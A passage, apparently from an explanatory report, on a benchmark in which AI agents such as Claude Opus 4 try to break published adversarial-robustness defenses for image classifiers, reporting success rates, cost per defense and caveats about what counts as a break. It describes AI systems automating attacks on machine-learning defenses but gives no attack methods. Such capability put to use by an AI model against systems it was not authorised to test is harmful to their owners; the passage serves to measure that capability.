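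Results improved within months. In the July 2025 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and that several agents combined broke 37%. The combined agents broke 87% of the course exercises, which suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty with the real defenses. In the first round, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

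Some of the agents' failures may be due to defenses that really are robust. The benchmark counts an attack on the CIFAR-10 challenge model as successful only if it reduces the model's accuracy below 43.57%, half the ordinary level. The strongest published attack left it at 44.00%, so every human attempt on that model would also have counted as a failure. But the benchmark includes only a few versions of adversarial training, so their robustness can explain only some of the unbroken defenses.

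Not every success is a definitive break, because the team sometimes ran a simplified version of a defense or used settings that did not suit it. Still, the first round cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than an expert's time. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and agents with newer models can probably break more defenses.
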